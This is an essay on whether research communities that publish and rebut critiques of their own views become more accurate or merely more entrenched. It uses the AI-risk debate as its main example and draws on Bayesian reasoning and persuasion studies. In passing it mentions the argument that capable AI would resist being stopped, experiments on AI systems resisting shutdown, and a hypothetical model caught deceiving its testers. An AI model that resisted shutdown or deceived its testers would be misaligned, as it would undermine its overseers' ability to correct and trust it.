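# When Answering Counterarguments Entrenches a Research Community's Views

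## What it means for a critique to test a belief

Research communities sometimes publish the strongest case they can make against their own views, together with a reply. Doing so may make their views more accurate, but it can also make them surer of themselves without teaching them anything. The practice has a good reputation because it looks like openness to error, and philosophers have recommended something like it since at least the nineteenth century. The debate over artificial intelligence is a good place to study the problem, because some researchers expect advanced systems to cause a catastrophe, others do not, and writers on each side publish and answer the other's arguments.

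Suppose twelve researchers believe that AI systems much more capable than people will probably escape human control. They publish an essay called "The Best Case Against Us". Its first half explains why control might be easy, and its second half replies point by point. They put the probability of losing control at about 70% both before and after writing it, but several of them are now more confident in that estimate.

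Two different histories fit these facts. The group may have picked the objection that worried them most, worked out what they would expect to see if it were right, looked for it, and not found it. If they had found it, they would have lowered their confidence to 40%. Or they may have picked objections they could already answer, and nothing they found could have changed their view. The essay might be word for word the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a sound view passed a test or the view was never at risk. That depends on what the group would have done if the objection had been a good one. The same applies to a group that believes AI will stay under control.

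### Credence, certainty and the parts of a critique

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, which for the twelve is 70%. *Attitude certainty* is how sure a person feels that their view is right. The psychologist Zakary Tormala illustrated the difference to Elizabeth MacBride (2015) with two people who both rate an airline 3 out of 10. One has flown with it many times and the other only once, so they can hold the same low rating with very different certainty. Tormala says the surer person will defend the view more, act on it more and give it up less readily.

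A survey that asks only for a probability can miss a change in confidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 61% chose the same probability band twice. Average confidence in the estimate still rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it also rose among people who chose the same band. Some bands were 20 percentage points wide, so some of these people may have changed their estimates without changing bands.

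The first half of the invented essay is a *steelman*, the strongest possible version of an opposing argument, often written by someone who rejects it. (People who use the term disagree about how useful steelmanning is; *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* defends it.) The essay as a whole is a *two-sided message*, a persuasive text that mentions opposing arguments. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, separates refutational messages, which try to answer the opposing arguments, as "The Best Case Against Us" does, from non-refutational ones, which only mention them.

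One way to check whether a steelman is fair is the *ideological Turing test*, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib in 2011. A person passes by stating an opposing view so well that its holders take it for their own. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberal social scientists, letting liberal readers ask questions for an hour, and having them vote on who was the impostor. Within days another libertarian, Ilya Somin, tried a looser version and described the outcome in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). More readers thought Somin had failed than succeeded, but they knew beforehand that he was the writer, which put them on their guard and spoiled the test. A research group that signs its own steelman has the same problem.

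Passing would still not be enough. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger matter in dispute. The twelve might write a case for easy control that every optimist would endorse but that addresses none of the cruxes behind their own 70%. They could then lose every point in the exchange and have no reason to change that number.

### Three forms of entrenchment

*Entrenchment* occurs when people encounter a counterargument and then, without good reason, move further from the critic's view, become more certain of their own, or become less responsive to later evidence. Each of these changes needs a different measurement.

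To detect movement away from the critic, which psychologists call *backfire*, one needs a credence from before the critique and another from after it. One also needs a comparison group that answers twice without reading anything, since people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* offers a usable model. It measured people's beliefs at the start, straight after a correction and again a week later, and compared them with those of people who had received no correction. It also used several questions for each belief, because single questions are often unreliable and earlier work had linked them to apparent backfire. The two experiments in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, with 388 and 532 participants, also included a group that rated the same statements twice without a correction. By that standard,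 one researcher's move from 70% to 75% after writing an essay is very weak evidence of backfire.

Measuring growth in certainty requires separate questions. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023) asked people how certain they were that they knew their true attitude, and how certain they were that it was the correct one to have, each on a nine-point scale. They measured the attitude itself separately. Such scales need careful wording. At the Harvard event, the top answer on the confidence question was "Completely confident (firm, unchangeable view)", which combines feeling sure with refusing to change one's mind.

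Reduced response to later evidence is the hardest of the three to observe, because it only appears when more evidence arrives. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, studied a small version of it in the laboratory. Participants watched moving dots, judged whether they were drifting left or right, rated their confidence, then watched a second sample and judged again. The second sample always moved in the same direction as the first, so it always supported the correct answer. The experimenters also adjusted the display to raise confidence without raising accuracy, and the participants whose confidence it raised most showed the largest drop in changes of mind. Recordings of brain activity likewise showed little processing of contrary evidence after a confident choice.

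That result comes from groups of 23 to 28 people looking at dots. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, reanalysed nine datasets in which 176 people judged the average colour of eight shapes. When these people rated their confidence, they instead gave too much weight to evidence against their own choice. The two findings can both be true, since the first concerns evidence that arrives after a confident decision and the second concerns how people become confident. Together they are a reason not to assume that confident people always discount opposing evidence.

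The same design could easily be used with a research group. Before the essay circulates, the group's members would write down what they would conclude from some future result, such as a new experiment on whether AI systems resist being switched off. When the result comes in, one would compare how much readers and non-readers of the essay change their views. Asking members how certain they are can't replace this comparison, because, as McGuire (1961) argued in research on "inoculating" people against persuasion, people who never meet objections stay highly confident but are easily persuaded when they meet a strong one.

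None of these measurements can show by itself that a change was unjustified. If the twelve looked for the result the critic predicted and didn't find it, they should be somewhat more confident than before. But a questionnaire would record the same rise in confidence in a group that had merely enjoyed winning.

### The two camps in the AI debate

One camp expects advanced AI to be hard to align, meaning hard to build so that it reliably pursues what people intend, and possibly fatal to humanity. They reason that a very capable system with almost any goal, even without malice, would have use for resources that people need and grounds to prevent anyone from stopping it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes among statements of this view Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". Others worry less about a single rogue system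 than about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and other institutions until they no longer control any of them. Members differ widely on the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about these risks, has said 50%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99%.

The other camp expects AI to be controllable, gradual in its effects or broadly beneficial, and often all three. Its members see AI systems as things people design, test, sell and withdraw, and they expect faults to show up in weaker versions while there is still time to fix them. They also think companies have good reason to want products that do what customers ask. Some add that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and may therefore grasp human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have, an argument Kestin put to Soares at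 Harvard. On this view, warnings of extinction are speculation about machines nobody has built, and slowing down would hold back medicine and science. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, regards the probability of an AI catastrophe as effectively zero.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found traces of both outlooks in two clusters of belief, which it labels "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The labels should be read with some caution, because the paper likens scepticism about AI safety to scepticism about climate science. Someone who doubts the risks might also object to the word "tool", since one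 can expect AI systems to act on their own and still stay under control.

Many researchers fit neither description. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), most of the 2,778 AI researchers in a much larger 2023 survey were optimistic, yet between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. On one of the survey's questions, which Kestin and Soares later adapted, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Someone who answers 5% expects things to go well but also thinks there is a one in twenty chance that humanity loses everything, so it is not obvious which camp they belong to.

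### What it means for a community to hold a view

Only individual people have credences, so "the alignment community believes" something is shorthand for facts about many people. The phrase could refer to several kinds of fact.

The median answer in a survey is the most direct measure, but it can move without anyone changing their mind. If nine members have credences of 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80 and 90%, the median is 60%. If the two most doubtful members leave, it rises to 70%, and a reader of the two surveys might wrongly conclude that members had become more confident. Following the same individuals over time avoids this mistake.

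Citations show whether members of a field use a critique at all, though a paper can collect hundreds of them from authors who mention it only to dismiss it. Grants are some evidence of what a field acts on, but they usually lag opinion and depend more on the beliefs of a few funders than on those of the field's members.

One can also ask which objections the members of a community can still name. Field came close to measuring this by asking experts whether they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. It is a central premise of the worried camp, yet 63% of the experts had either never heard of it or had only heard the name. (In the paper's abstract, the share who had heard of it at all is only 21%, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure.) The least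 concerned experts were the least familiar with such terms. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but people who find a worry implausible also have little reason to read about it. AI safety researchers knew less than the others about some of the harder ideas in ordinary machine learning. People can know a term without being able to state the argument behind it, so these figures only hint at how either camp would do on an ideological Turing test.

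A published critique also affects its author and its readers differently. The author spends weeks composing replies, and Tormala told MacBride that people often feel more certain of an attitude after defending it. Tormala even suggested firming up voters' intentions by asking them to write down what they would say to someone who disagrees. The remark comes from an interview about business uses of persuasion research, but "The Best Case Against Us" is uncomfortably close to the same exercise. Other members of the group mostly read the result. They may first see the objection together with a reply, and conclude that someone has dealt with it.

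Outsiders have no stake in the group's view and may know nothing about the dispute. Among the 15 people at the Harvard event who had heard only a little about AI risk, nine raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion. Without a comparison group, Kestin and Soares also could not separate the effect of the talk from that of the counterarguments. Still, an average over the whole room would have hidden the difference between the two groups.

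### Mill's demand

The oldest clear statement of the problem is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). After arguing that a received opinion may be false, Mill supposes that it is true and asks how people will hold it if they never hear it seriously disputed. He answers that they will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth", forgetting the grounds for it and, in time, much of its meaning. Mill writes, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He exempts mathematics, where he thinks all the argument is on one side. On any subject where opinions can reasonably differ, he argues, the truth depends on a balance between two sets of reasons, and a person who cannot weigh one of the sets has no ground for preferring either opinion.

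Mill thinks people should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who are trying as hard as they can to win, because only then will a listener feel how strong the other side's case is. Hearing the arguments from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations supplied, is not enough. Mill accepts the steelman only as a substitute for when an important truth has no opponents. People should then imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. The twelve researchers can't justify relying on steelmen this way, because the people who disagree with them are easy to find.

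Mill also considers a division of labour in which ordinary members need not know the objections, so long as somebody competent has answered them. He compares this to the Catholic Church of his day, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to refute them and kept the books from the laity. Even then, Mill says, the members need some assurance that the answers are good, and he asks how anyone can know that an answer is satisfactory if the objectors have had no chance to show that it is not. This is perhaps the most practical point in the argument for a research community, because a reply that the critic has never seen has only its author's authority behind it.

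In *Contemplating the Opposition*, Iordanou and Kuhn (2020) tested Mill's claim that it matters whether an opponent believes the view they defend. The participants were 131 pupils aged ten and eleven, who debated whether their country should make electricity from gas or from the sun. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of two arrangements. In some classes, pairs of pupils argued over instant messages with pairs from the other side. In the rest, pairs talked only with their own side and were told to anticipate what the opponents would say and plan a response. This is nearly what a community does when it writes and answers its own steelman. All the pupils saw the same 24 pieces of information over the same number of sessions.

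In their final essays, 16 pupils who had argued with real opponents granted at least one point against their own side or in favour of the other, compared with only four of those who had prepared with allies. They usually rebutted the point immediately. The groups were similar on much else; for instance, 62% and 63% attacked the opposing position. When the pupils wrote about banning cigarette sales, a subject they had not debated, almost nobody in either group conceded anything. The researchers deliberately chose a topic on which children had no entrenched views, and adults who have staked a career on an answer may respond quite differently to an opponent. Iordanou and Kuhn also scored arguments rather than credences, so the study supports Mill on whether people take in the other side's case but does not show whether their own beliefs become more accurate.

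## When surviving a critique is a reason to believe more

Bayes' rule, the part of probability theory that deals with learning from evidence, gives a standard for how far a critique should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 60% means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the view is true than if it is false.

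Suppose a research group gives its main view a credence of 60% and asks an able outsider to attack it. The outsider has a 90% chance of finding no serious flaw if the view is true, and a 30% chance if it is false, because even good critics miss things. If the outsider finds no serious flaw, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and the credence from 60% to 82%. The group then has good reason to be more confident in its view. If the outsider finds a serious flaw, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.7, or one seventh, and the group's credence should fall to 18%.

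A group may instead pick the objections and write the critique itself, as in "The Best Case Against Us". People rarely publish an objection that they think refutes their own position, so the chance that the essay reports no serious flaw might be 95% if the view is true and 85% if it is false. The ratio is about 1.12, and the credence should rise only to 63%. If the group would have published a confident rebuttal whatever the critique contained, both chances are 100% and the existence of the rebuttal is no evidence for the view.

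| Who writes the critique | Chance of "no serious flaw" if the view is true | The same chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence if no flaw turns up | Credence if one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An able outsider | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 82% | 18% |
| The group itself | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 63% | 33% |
| The group, with a rebuttal certain in advance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | Cannot happen |

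The last row concerns only the fact that a rebuttal exists. A reader may still learn a lot from the rebuttal's contents, such as an experiment they had not heard of or a mistake in the objection that they can check. But a reader who skims it or can't follow the technical parts mostly learns that some members of the group were not persuaded, which they could have guessed.

These figures are invented, and in a real case nobody would know them exactly. The chance that the critic finds nothing when the view is false matters most. If it is 60% instead of 30%, the outsider's failure to find a flaw should raise the group's confidence only to 69%. The members are badly placed to estimate this chance, because anyone pleased with a clean result has a motive to think highly of the critic. They can partly check their estimate by looking at how often the same critic has caught errors in work that later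 turned out to be wrong.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand without using credences. She holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, one that would very probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Mayo rejects the Bayesian approach and wants to judge methods by how reliably they catch errors, whatever the investigators believed beforehand. Under both approaches, the self-written essay adds little support for its claim, because objections chosen for being answerable had little chance of exposing anything. Both also allow someone who gives the claim a 10% chance of being true and someone who gives it 90% to agree, before a review starts, on how likely the review is to catch a mistake.

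### When a group expects to become surer

A group should not expect a fair review to raise its credence on average. In the example with the outsider, the members should expect a clean result 66% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) and a serious flaw 34% of the time. Their credence would be 82% after a clean result and 18% after a serious flaw, and the average weighted by those chances is 60%, the same as before the review. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, states the general principle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in a 2007 post of the same name. Before the evidence arrives, the probability-weighted average of one's possible later credences must equal one's current credence. A likely small rise must therefore balance an unlikely large fall. With the self-written essay, the members have a 91% chance of going up by less than three points and a 9%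 chance of falling to 33%.

If members say beforehand that writing the essay is bound to strengthen their position, either they should already hold the stronger position or the essay isn't testing their position. A member who would never seriously consider lowering their confidence to 33% isn't justified in raising it to 63%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a real test of a view counts as evidence only once. If the group treats the outsider's failed objection as three separate failures, it multiplies the odds by 3 three times and reaches 98% confidence, when the evidence supports 82%. This mistake is much easier to make over a year in which the outsider's review comes out, a podcast discusses it and a conference speaker remarks that the view has held up well against criticism than in a written calculation. Some experiments have also found that merely resisting an argument can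 make people more certain of their views.

Several critics may provide little more evidence than one. Suppose a second outsider trained with the first, uses the same methods and has read the first review. If the view is false, they will probably miss whatever the first missed, say 80% of the time. If it is true, they will find nothing 96% of the time. The second clean result then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the credence from 82% to 84%.

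Yudkowsky described a subtler form of the mistake, also in 2007. A person hears a new argument against their view, reviews the old arguments for it, finds that they still outweigh the new one, and feels surer. But the person's starting credence already included the old arguments. Suppose the known support for a view takes someone from even odds to 60%, and a critic then offers a new argument with a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The credence should fall to 55%. If the person counts the known support again alongside the new argument, the credence rises to 64%. Five independent arguments of that strength should lower the credence from 60% to 33%, but a person who counts the old support again each time ends at 79%.

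It is sensible for someone who has forgotten the reasons for a view to review them, provided they review the objections too. If a community thinks it has answered an objection but its reply removes only half of the objection's force, the other half should still lower the community's confidence in the view.

### Dismissing evidence because the view is true

By this account, people may grow surer after a critique only if it could have gone against them or if it taught them something new. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that people may grow surer in other cases too. The boldest argument is a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke raised in an unpublished lecture and Gilbert Harman first discussed in print in 1973. *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (Kelly, 2008) presents a form of it. Suppose a researcher has good grounds for believing that AI will stay under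 control. If that is true, any evidence to the contrary is misleading. People who want the truth should ignore misleading evidence, so it seems the researcher may ignore every paper that argues the opposite. Kelly cites a real case from C. S. Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed Peirce's mind about free trade.

Harman answers that the researcher was justified in expecting contrary evidence to be misleading given what they knew at the time, but a new paper changes what they know. If it leaves them with too little reason to believe that AI will stay under control, they also lose their reason for calling the paper misleading. Kelly adds that if two equally reliable authorities disagree, a dogmatist will side permanently with the one they happened to consult first, perhaps because that office was closer to home. Someone who comes to AI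 research through a reading group run by one of the camps is in much the same position.

Kelly allows exceptions. Zeno's contemporaries could not say what was wrong with his proofs that motion is impossible, but they were right to conclude that something was. A community could dismiss arguments in this way only if its own belief were about as secure as the belief that things move. A forecast about machines that nobody has built, whether of catastrophe or of safety, is far less secure than that.

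### Reading hostile evidence more carefully

People who see mixed evidence, as in a well-known 1979 study of views on capital punishment, usually examine the evidence against their view more closely than the evidence for it. Many of the faults they find are real. Kelly thinks this can be reasonable. He imagines Cebes, who talks with Socrates in one of Plato's dialogues, as someone convinced that people have no immortal souls. Socrates argues that they do. If Cebes rejects the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is a dogmatist. But his disbelief might lead him to check the argument so carefully that he finds a word used in two senses. That flaw is then his reason for rejecting the argument, and it is as good a reason as it would be for someone who wanted Socrates to be right.

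Kelly makes the same case for explanations. People who are surprised by a finding look for other explanations, and a plausible rival weakens the support for the original explanation. Scientists also put far more work into results that conflict with accepted theory than into results that fit it, and few people call them irrational for this.

A group's criticisms can all be correct and still add up to a biased conclusion. Suppose twenty studies bear on a question, ten on each side. Three on each side have a fatal flaw and carry no information, and each sound study shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. A group that checks only the studies against its view discards the three flawed ones and weighs the remaining seven against all ten on its own side. Its credence rises from 60% to about 84%, although the evidence is balanced.

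Kelly accepts that this is a bias. He thinks people who are unaware of the habit can reasonably trust the evidence they have, just as someone can reasonably dislike a stranger when their only informant has secretly held back every flattering story. But once people learn of the habit, they should become less confident in the views it probably favored. In the example, the group should count its ten unchecked studies as about seven.

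So the defence covers only people who have never heard of the problem, which excludes AI researchers. Yudkowsky's essays on biased reasoning are widely read among people who expect catastrophe, and most academic sceptics will have learned about confirmation bias long before they heard of AI safety.

### When one result supports opposite conclusions

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, start from the fact that two people may assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob both see that white is ahead in an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, and Bob thinks Jones is. Without either of them reasoning badly, Alice becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player, and Bob becomes more confident that Jones is.

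They also proved that two people must revise their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they began, if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis and their other disagreements bear on the evidence only through the hypothesis. They can move in opposite directions only if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as who is playing white. That condition also allows them to move towards each other, so it does not by itself favour polarization.

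One of the paper's models fits a common attitude in disputed fields. Alice is 80% sure of a claim but thinks that most experts probably reject it. She also thinks that if the experts are wrong, their biases will make studies equally likely to come out either way. She then reads one study for the claim and one against. Conflicting results are more likely when the consensus is mistaken, and Alice thinks the consensus is probably against her, so the two studies together should make her more confident. With the paper's numbers, her credence should rise from 80% to about 88%. Bob, who starts with the opposite beliefs, should go from 20% to about 12%.

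Jern and colleagues also discuss a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, in which people read about a nuclear plant breakdown that ended safely. Supporters of nuclear power became more certain that it was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was not. The supporters may have expected breakdowns and cared about whether the safeguards worked, while the opponents may have counted any breakdown as a danger. People can split in the same way when an AI company catches one of its models deceiving testers, because some focus on the deception and others on the fact that the company caught it.

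Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiments can't rule out the possibility that participants reasoned as the models do. For a research community the excuse is easier to check, because it requires that members already held the further belief when the result came in. They can show this by writing down beforehand what they would conclude from each outcome. A group that would grow surer whatever the outcome has broken the rule about expected evidence. If a failure that the company contains is evidence of safety, an uncontained one must be evidence of danger, and if a deceptive model is evidence of danger, an honest one must be at least slight evidence of safety. Once the further belief is on paper, critics can also attack it directly, and it may well be a crux.

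### When evidence is hard to interpret

In the models of Jern and colleagues, neither Alice nor Bob could have known beforehand which way the evidence would push them, but real people often know. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that this conflicts with standard Bayesian theory, which requires a person's present belief to match their best estimate of their later belief (the principle of expected evidence). *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) gives everyday violations, such as foreseeing that a book by Steven Pinker will make you more optimistic about the economic system and that one by Thomas Piketty will make you less so. Dorst argues that such predictable shifts can still be rational when the evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that people can't be sure how they should respond to it.

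His main example is a word puzzle. A fair coin decides whether a string of letters and blanks can form an English word, and Haley has seven seconds to find one. If she finds a word, she knows she should be certain there is one. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one. Suppose she finds half of the words that exist. On the standard account, finding nothing should always lower her credence that there is a word from 1/2 to 1/3, and her average credence across both outcomes is still 1/2.

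Dorst adds that a string with a hidden word may look like it contains one, and that Haley can be sensitive to this without being sure of it. When she misses a real word, her credence should then be 2/3 instead of 1/3. Her average credence becomes 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1, or about 58%. She is never less accurate than under the standard account, and sometimes more so, yet she can expect to end up more confident than she began. A standard Bayesian will object that Haley is using information about how the string looks that the standard model leaves out. Dorst replies that this objection assumes people can always tell for certain which signals they have received.

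Dorst also ran an experiment in which some participants saw a solvable string when a coin landed heads, and others saw one when it landed tails. Afterwards the average credence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Credences diverged far less among people who drew marbles from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but much less ambiguous. The experiment shows that people drift in the direction he predicted, but it can't settle whether they are rational to do so.

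Dorst compares searching an opponent's study for flaws to searching for a word. Someone who finds a flaw knows what to make of it, but someone who finds none can't tell whether the study is sound. Dorst thinks each search should still make a person more accurate on average. Because people are better at finding flaws in studies they disagree with, those studies are often the best ones to check at any given moment. Unlike Kelly, Dorst thinks this is true even for people who know they are scrutinizing opposing studies more closely.

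This should do little to reassure a research community. Dorst also proves that a long enough series of such steps can predictably take someone from 50% to near certainty, and he concedes that a person choosing a policy for their whole life would expect to be more accurate by checking both sides evenly. In the proof, Haley forgets each string after judging it and keeps only her credence. Individuals have to take evidence as it comes and forget most of the details, but a community can choose a policy. It can record which studies it checked and how thoroughly, and it can give the studies that support its views to people who are motivated to find flaws in them.

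### Warnings about what critics will say

Most members of a community first hear about its critics from other members. The philosopher Endre Begby describes one effect of this, which he calls *evidential preemption*. A speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that other people will soon contradict it. The speaker adds that this should not worry them, because the contrary evidence is misleading or the speaker has already taken it into account.

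When a speaker has predicted a critic's argument and the critic then makes it, the listeners learn little from hearing it. If they start out 60% confident in the view, and think the argument was 95% likely to come up if the view is true and 97% likely if it is false, their confidence falls only to about 59.5%. The successful prediction also gives them some reason to trust the speaker's next one. This can happen without any of them reasoning badly, as long as they trusted the speaker at the start.

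Both camps in the AI debate can warn newcomers to discount the other side's arguments. A safety researcher might say that people at AI companies will call the risks speculative because their salaries depend on it, and a sceptic might say that safety researchers will present frightening experiments because their grants depend on it. Either warning could be accurate, but each needs evidence that the other side would be about as likely to make its argument if it were false as if it were true. Hinton's departure from Google counts against the first warning, and a safety researcher who publishes a reassuring result counts against the second.

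"The Best Case Against Us" can unintentionally have the same effect, because it presents each objection with a reply. This does no harm if the essay states the objection at full strength and answers it well. If it states a weaker version, members who later hear the strong one may mistake it for the version they read and stop listening.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes *epistemic bubbles*, whose members don't hear outsiders, from *echo chambers*, whose members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Contact with outsiders can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because hostile outsiders behave as members expected. A community that publishes critiques of itself is evidently not in a bubble, but it could still be an echo chamber. Begby argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that echo chambers don't require irrational members. In his view,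 beliefs can polarize within a group and between opposing groups without any individual making a mistake, yet the two processes together can leave the group as a whole reasoning badly.

### A model of scientists who distrust dissenters

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, built a computer model in which honest scientists who share all their data can still become permanently divided. Their motivating example was the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, where physicians on both sides want to help patients and read the same papers but distrust each other's findings. The model has between 2 and 20 scientists, who choose between two options, A and B, such as two treatments. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B is better, but the scientists know only that it is either better or worse than A by a fixed amount.

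1. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better.
2. Those above 50% try B a fixed number of times. The others use A, which teaches them nothing new.
3. Everyone reports their results to everyone else.
4. The scientists update fully on their own results. They give a colleague's results less weight the further that colleague's credence is from their own.

The last step is the only change from an older model in which communities always end up agreeing. A scientist who hears a report gives it this much credence:

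credence in the report = 1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *d* is the gap between the two scientists' credences, *m* sets how quickly mistrust grows with that gap, and *p* is how probable the scientist thought the result was before hearing of it. The scientist accepts the report completely when the gap is zero and ignores it once *d* × *m* reaches 1. If *m* is 2, for instance, scientists ignore anyone whose credence is 50 percentage points or more from theirs.

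O'Connor and Weatherall work through a case with two scientists, one 60% confident that B is better and the other 30%. The first tries B ten times, succeeds seven times, and becomes 88% confident. With full trust, the same result would take the second to 68%, but because of the discount, the second reaches only 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second will give the next report even less weight. If the gap grows large enough while the second is still below 50%, the second stops listening. Scientists below 50% don't try B, so the second will never produce the evidence that could correct the mistake.

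Without any mistrust, every simulated community reached agreement, usually on B. Over all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of communities agreed on B, 10% agreed on A and 50% split permanently. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings and a single permanent dissenter counts as a split. The more reliable finding is the general pattern that greater mistrust produced more splits and more people with the false belief. When *m* was 1, nobody stopped listening completely and every community reached agreement, but it took two or three times as long as with no mistrust. In another version, scientists treated reports from distant colleagues as evidence for the opposite conclusion, a form of backfire, and more of them usually ended up wrong.

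Everyone in the model is honest and competent, so it leaves out the best reason for mistrust. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette makers set up in 1954. It spread misleading results, so scientists had good reason to discount what it told them. The model's scientists also exchange only data and never criticise a study or answer an objection, so it can't show what publishing a steelman would do. It leaves out the benefits a field may gain when a minority keeps working on an unpopular idea. And its scientists can try B as often as they like, whereas nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction. The model therefore can't show that mistrust caused the split over AI, though it does show that a lasting split doesn't prove either side is dishonest or stupid.

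O'Connor and Weatherall suggest two remedies. One is to have neutral researchers review the evidence, since each side may trust people whose views are closer to its own. The other is to distrust sources whose results keep differing from most others' results, rather than sources whose beliefs differ from one's own. An AI research group could apply the second remedy to experiments on existing systems, where several teams can run the same test and compare results. It would be much harder to apply to forecasts of catastrophe, because there are no repeated results to compare.

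## Experiments on two-sided messages and inoculation

The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's model never read rebuttals, but psychologists have measured how rebuttals affect real people since the Second World War, usually because they wanted to persuade an audience or keep it persuaded. They seldom asked whether the audience ended up closer to the truth, so some care is needed in applying their results to a research community.

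### The army broadcasts of 1945

Early in 1945 the US Army worried that its soldiers had become too hopeful about a quick end to the war. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield compared two radio programmes on the subject, and their report appears in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). In both programmes a commentator concluded that beating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version ran for 15 minutes and gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances in the Pacific and the size of the Japanese army. The two-sided version added four minutes in which the commentator discussed American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses, but argued that beating Japan would still be hard.

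The soldiers did not know they were in an experiment. They filled in what looked like a general War Department survey, and the following week 214 of them heard one programme and 214 heard the other during an ordinary training meeting. A control group of 197 heard neither. To measure each programme's effect, the researchers took the share of men who raised their estimate of the war's length by at least half a year and subtracted the share who lowered it. They then subtracted the control group's net change, calculated the same way.

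| Soldiers | Net share moved by the one-sided programme | Net share moved by the two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| Already expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

The two-sided programme worked better than the one-sided one on men who disagreed with it and on better-educated men. It did poorly among men who already agreed because of those who had not finished high school, among whom the one-sided programme moved a net 64% and the two-sided one a net −3%. High-school graduates who already agreed responded better to the two-sided version, by 54% to 39%. These graduates most resemble the readers of "The Best Case Against Us", but there were few of them, since only about one man in four initially expected a long war.

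Both programmes left out the possibility that the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan. Many soldiers were already thinking about this, because less than a week before the broadcasts Moscow had announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Tokyo. In the two-sided audience, 23% wrote that the programme should have mentioned Russia, against 13% in the one-sided audience. Among men who expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of Russian help, only 37% thought the two-sided programme did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided programme. Hovland and colleagues concluded that a speaker who seems to promise both sides loses credibility by omitting an argument the audience knows. A community that leaves the best objection out of its steelman will therefore lose credibility with outside critics, but probably not with its own newer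 members, who may never have heard the objection.

The forecast was also wrong. Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after victory in Europe. Most military experts had expected a long war, so the commentator may have been reasonable to repeat their view. Still, the soldiers who expected a short war were closer to the truth, and the programme that acknowledged their reasons was more effective at persuading them otherwise.

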